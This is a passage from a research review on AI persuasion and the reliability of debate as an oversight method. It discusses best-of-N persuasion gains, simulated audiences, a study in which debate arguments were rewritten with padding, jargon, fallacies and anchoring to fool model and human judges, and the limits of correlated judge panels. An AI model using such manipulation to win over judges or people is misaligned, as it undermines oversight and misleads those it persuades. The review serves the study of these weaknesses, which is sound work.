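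This method is best-of-N with a preference model trained on human reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues then measured its effect on new people. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

For two open Llama models, selecting replies this way increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points on average. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts vary less, so choosing among them helps less.

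The share of the Llama models' claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell slightly, by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised that share by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

People seemed to respond to the amount of information more than to falsehoods. Across different persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They therefore think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

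However, the number of claims explains only part of the benefit of selecting replies. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point benefit. The fine-tuned model must also have detected something else that persuades people.

The experiment doesn't show that training on human reactions was necessary, because it didn't test using an ordinary GPT-4o to select the replies, which might have worked nearly as well. The chatbot also had no opponent, so the gain might be smaller in a debate.

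Hackenburg and colleagues also tested reward models that used personal information, such as someone's age, politics and initial opinion. No method of personalising the messages added more than one point to the average effect. A model may therefore be a useful stand-in without imitating each human judge. Similarly, in the COVID-19 experiment, giving a model judge the participants' personas did not improve its agreement with them in debates.

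### Models that act as the audience without special training

It would be cheaper to ask an ordinary model how persuasive it finds an argument. Anthropic's *Measuring Model Persuasiveness* (2024) reports that people found each newer generation of Claude more persuasive than the last, which gave automated scores a clear trend to match. The researchers also had models rate the arguments in a similar procedure. They write, in a passage quoted in *Can We Predict Persuasiveness Better Than Anthropic*, that these scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness".

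Later results are more mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that simulated voters changed their minds more often and by more than real voters did, but the pattern across persuading models was similar for both groups. If this holds in debate, a simulated audience could rank debaters correctly while exaggerating how much people's verdicts would change.

The ranking can also depend on how researchers build the simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a simulated person whose beliefs were linked in a network of probabilities, based on measurements of how people's beliefs changed during conversations. With a deliberately naive persuader, the ordinary model's belief shifted by 0.076 and the network's by −0.069. Leading models also ranked differently as persuaders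 in the two simulations.

A language model scored the network 81.3 for human likeness and the ordinary model 64.7. The original problem remains, because someone has to check whether the scoring model accurately judges human likeness.

### Manipulated debates that passed a screening by models

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used simulated judges to choose debate arguments, then tested those arguments on people. They wrote debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or anchoring the judge on early information.

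Six language models judged each debate before and after the rewrite. A rewrite passed if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, the researchers generated another rewrite. This process is a mild form of optimisation against a panel of model judges.

Then 369 people each judged one debate. The manipulations shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured against a debate without manipulation, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other would change a side's share of verdicts by about 17 points.

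At least some arguments that sway models therefore also sway people when both sides have spoken. It's unclear from the experiment how much the screening helped, because people never saw the rewrites that failed it. The rewrites might have worked just as well without screening, since the researchers based them on biases already known in people or models.

The opponents were also at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues regenerated only the manipulated side's turns, so the opponent's rebuttal still responded to the original argument. An opponent that had read the manipulated version could have pointed out the fallacy or the padding.

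None of the four manipulations had a significant effect on its own. The largest estimate was for longer arguments, at 11.1 points (p = 0.052 before correction for multiple tests). This is some of the first evidence on whether people share the models' preference for the longer side, but the longer version also included an extra supporting reason, so people may have responded to that instead of the length.

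The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less vulnerable, choosing it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have become suspicious of that side because they already found its case weak.

### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to use several judges, so a trick has to work on most of them. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues described this argument and tested several kinds of panel.

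A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's average error. If K judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the formula implies that they are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table applies this to a few values.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit for any number |
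|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Real correlations can be near the bottom of the table. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels made of copies of one model on a benchmark for judges and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel had an accuracy of 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points higher than the best single judge.

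A panel of models meant to stand in for people should also disagree when people do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether panels of different models reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, and found that correlated errors severely limited their ability to do so. The best single judge also outperformed the panel.

Disagreement within a panel isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of decisions. The researchers had no human verdicts to show which judges were right, so they did not rely on the panel for their main findings.

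Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people in panels, giving more weight to confident ones, and found that accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individual judges averaged about 61% afterwards. The percentages imply that there were only 72 groups, so voting gave the right answer in about three more groups than a typical individual would have. Discussing the debate with other people did not raise accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it), and discussing it with two language models raised accuracy by three points, which was not statistically significant.

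Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of models, and seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong.

Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were now more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing the models.

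These results come from ordinary debates, and Carro and colleagues caution that they provide little evidence about the worst case, in which debaters look for claims that a panel will wrongly accept. In Zhou's experiment, training against three models at once produced wrong answers that a fourth also accepted, which is a reason to expect that optimisation would find such claims.
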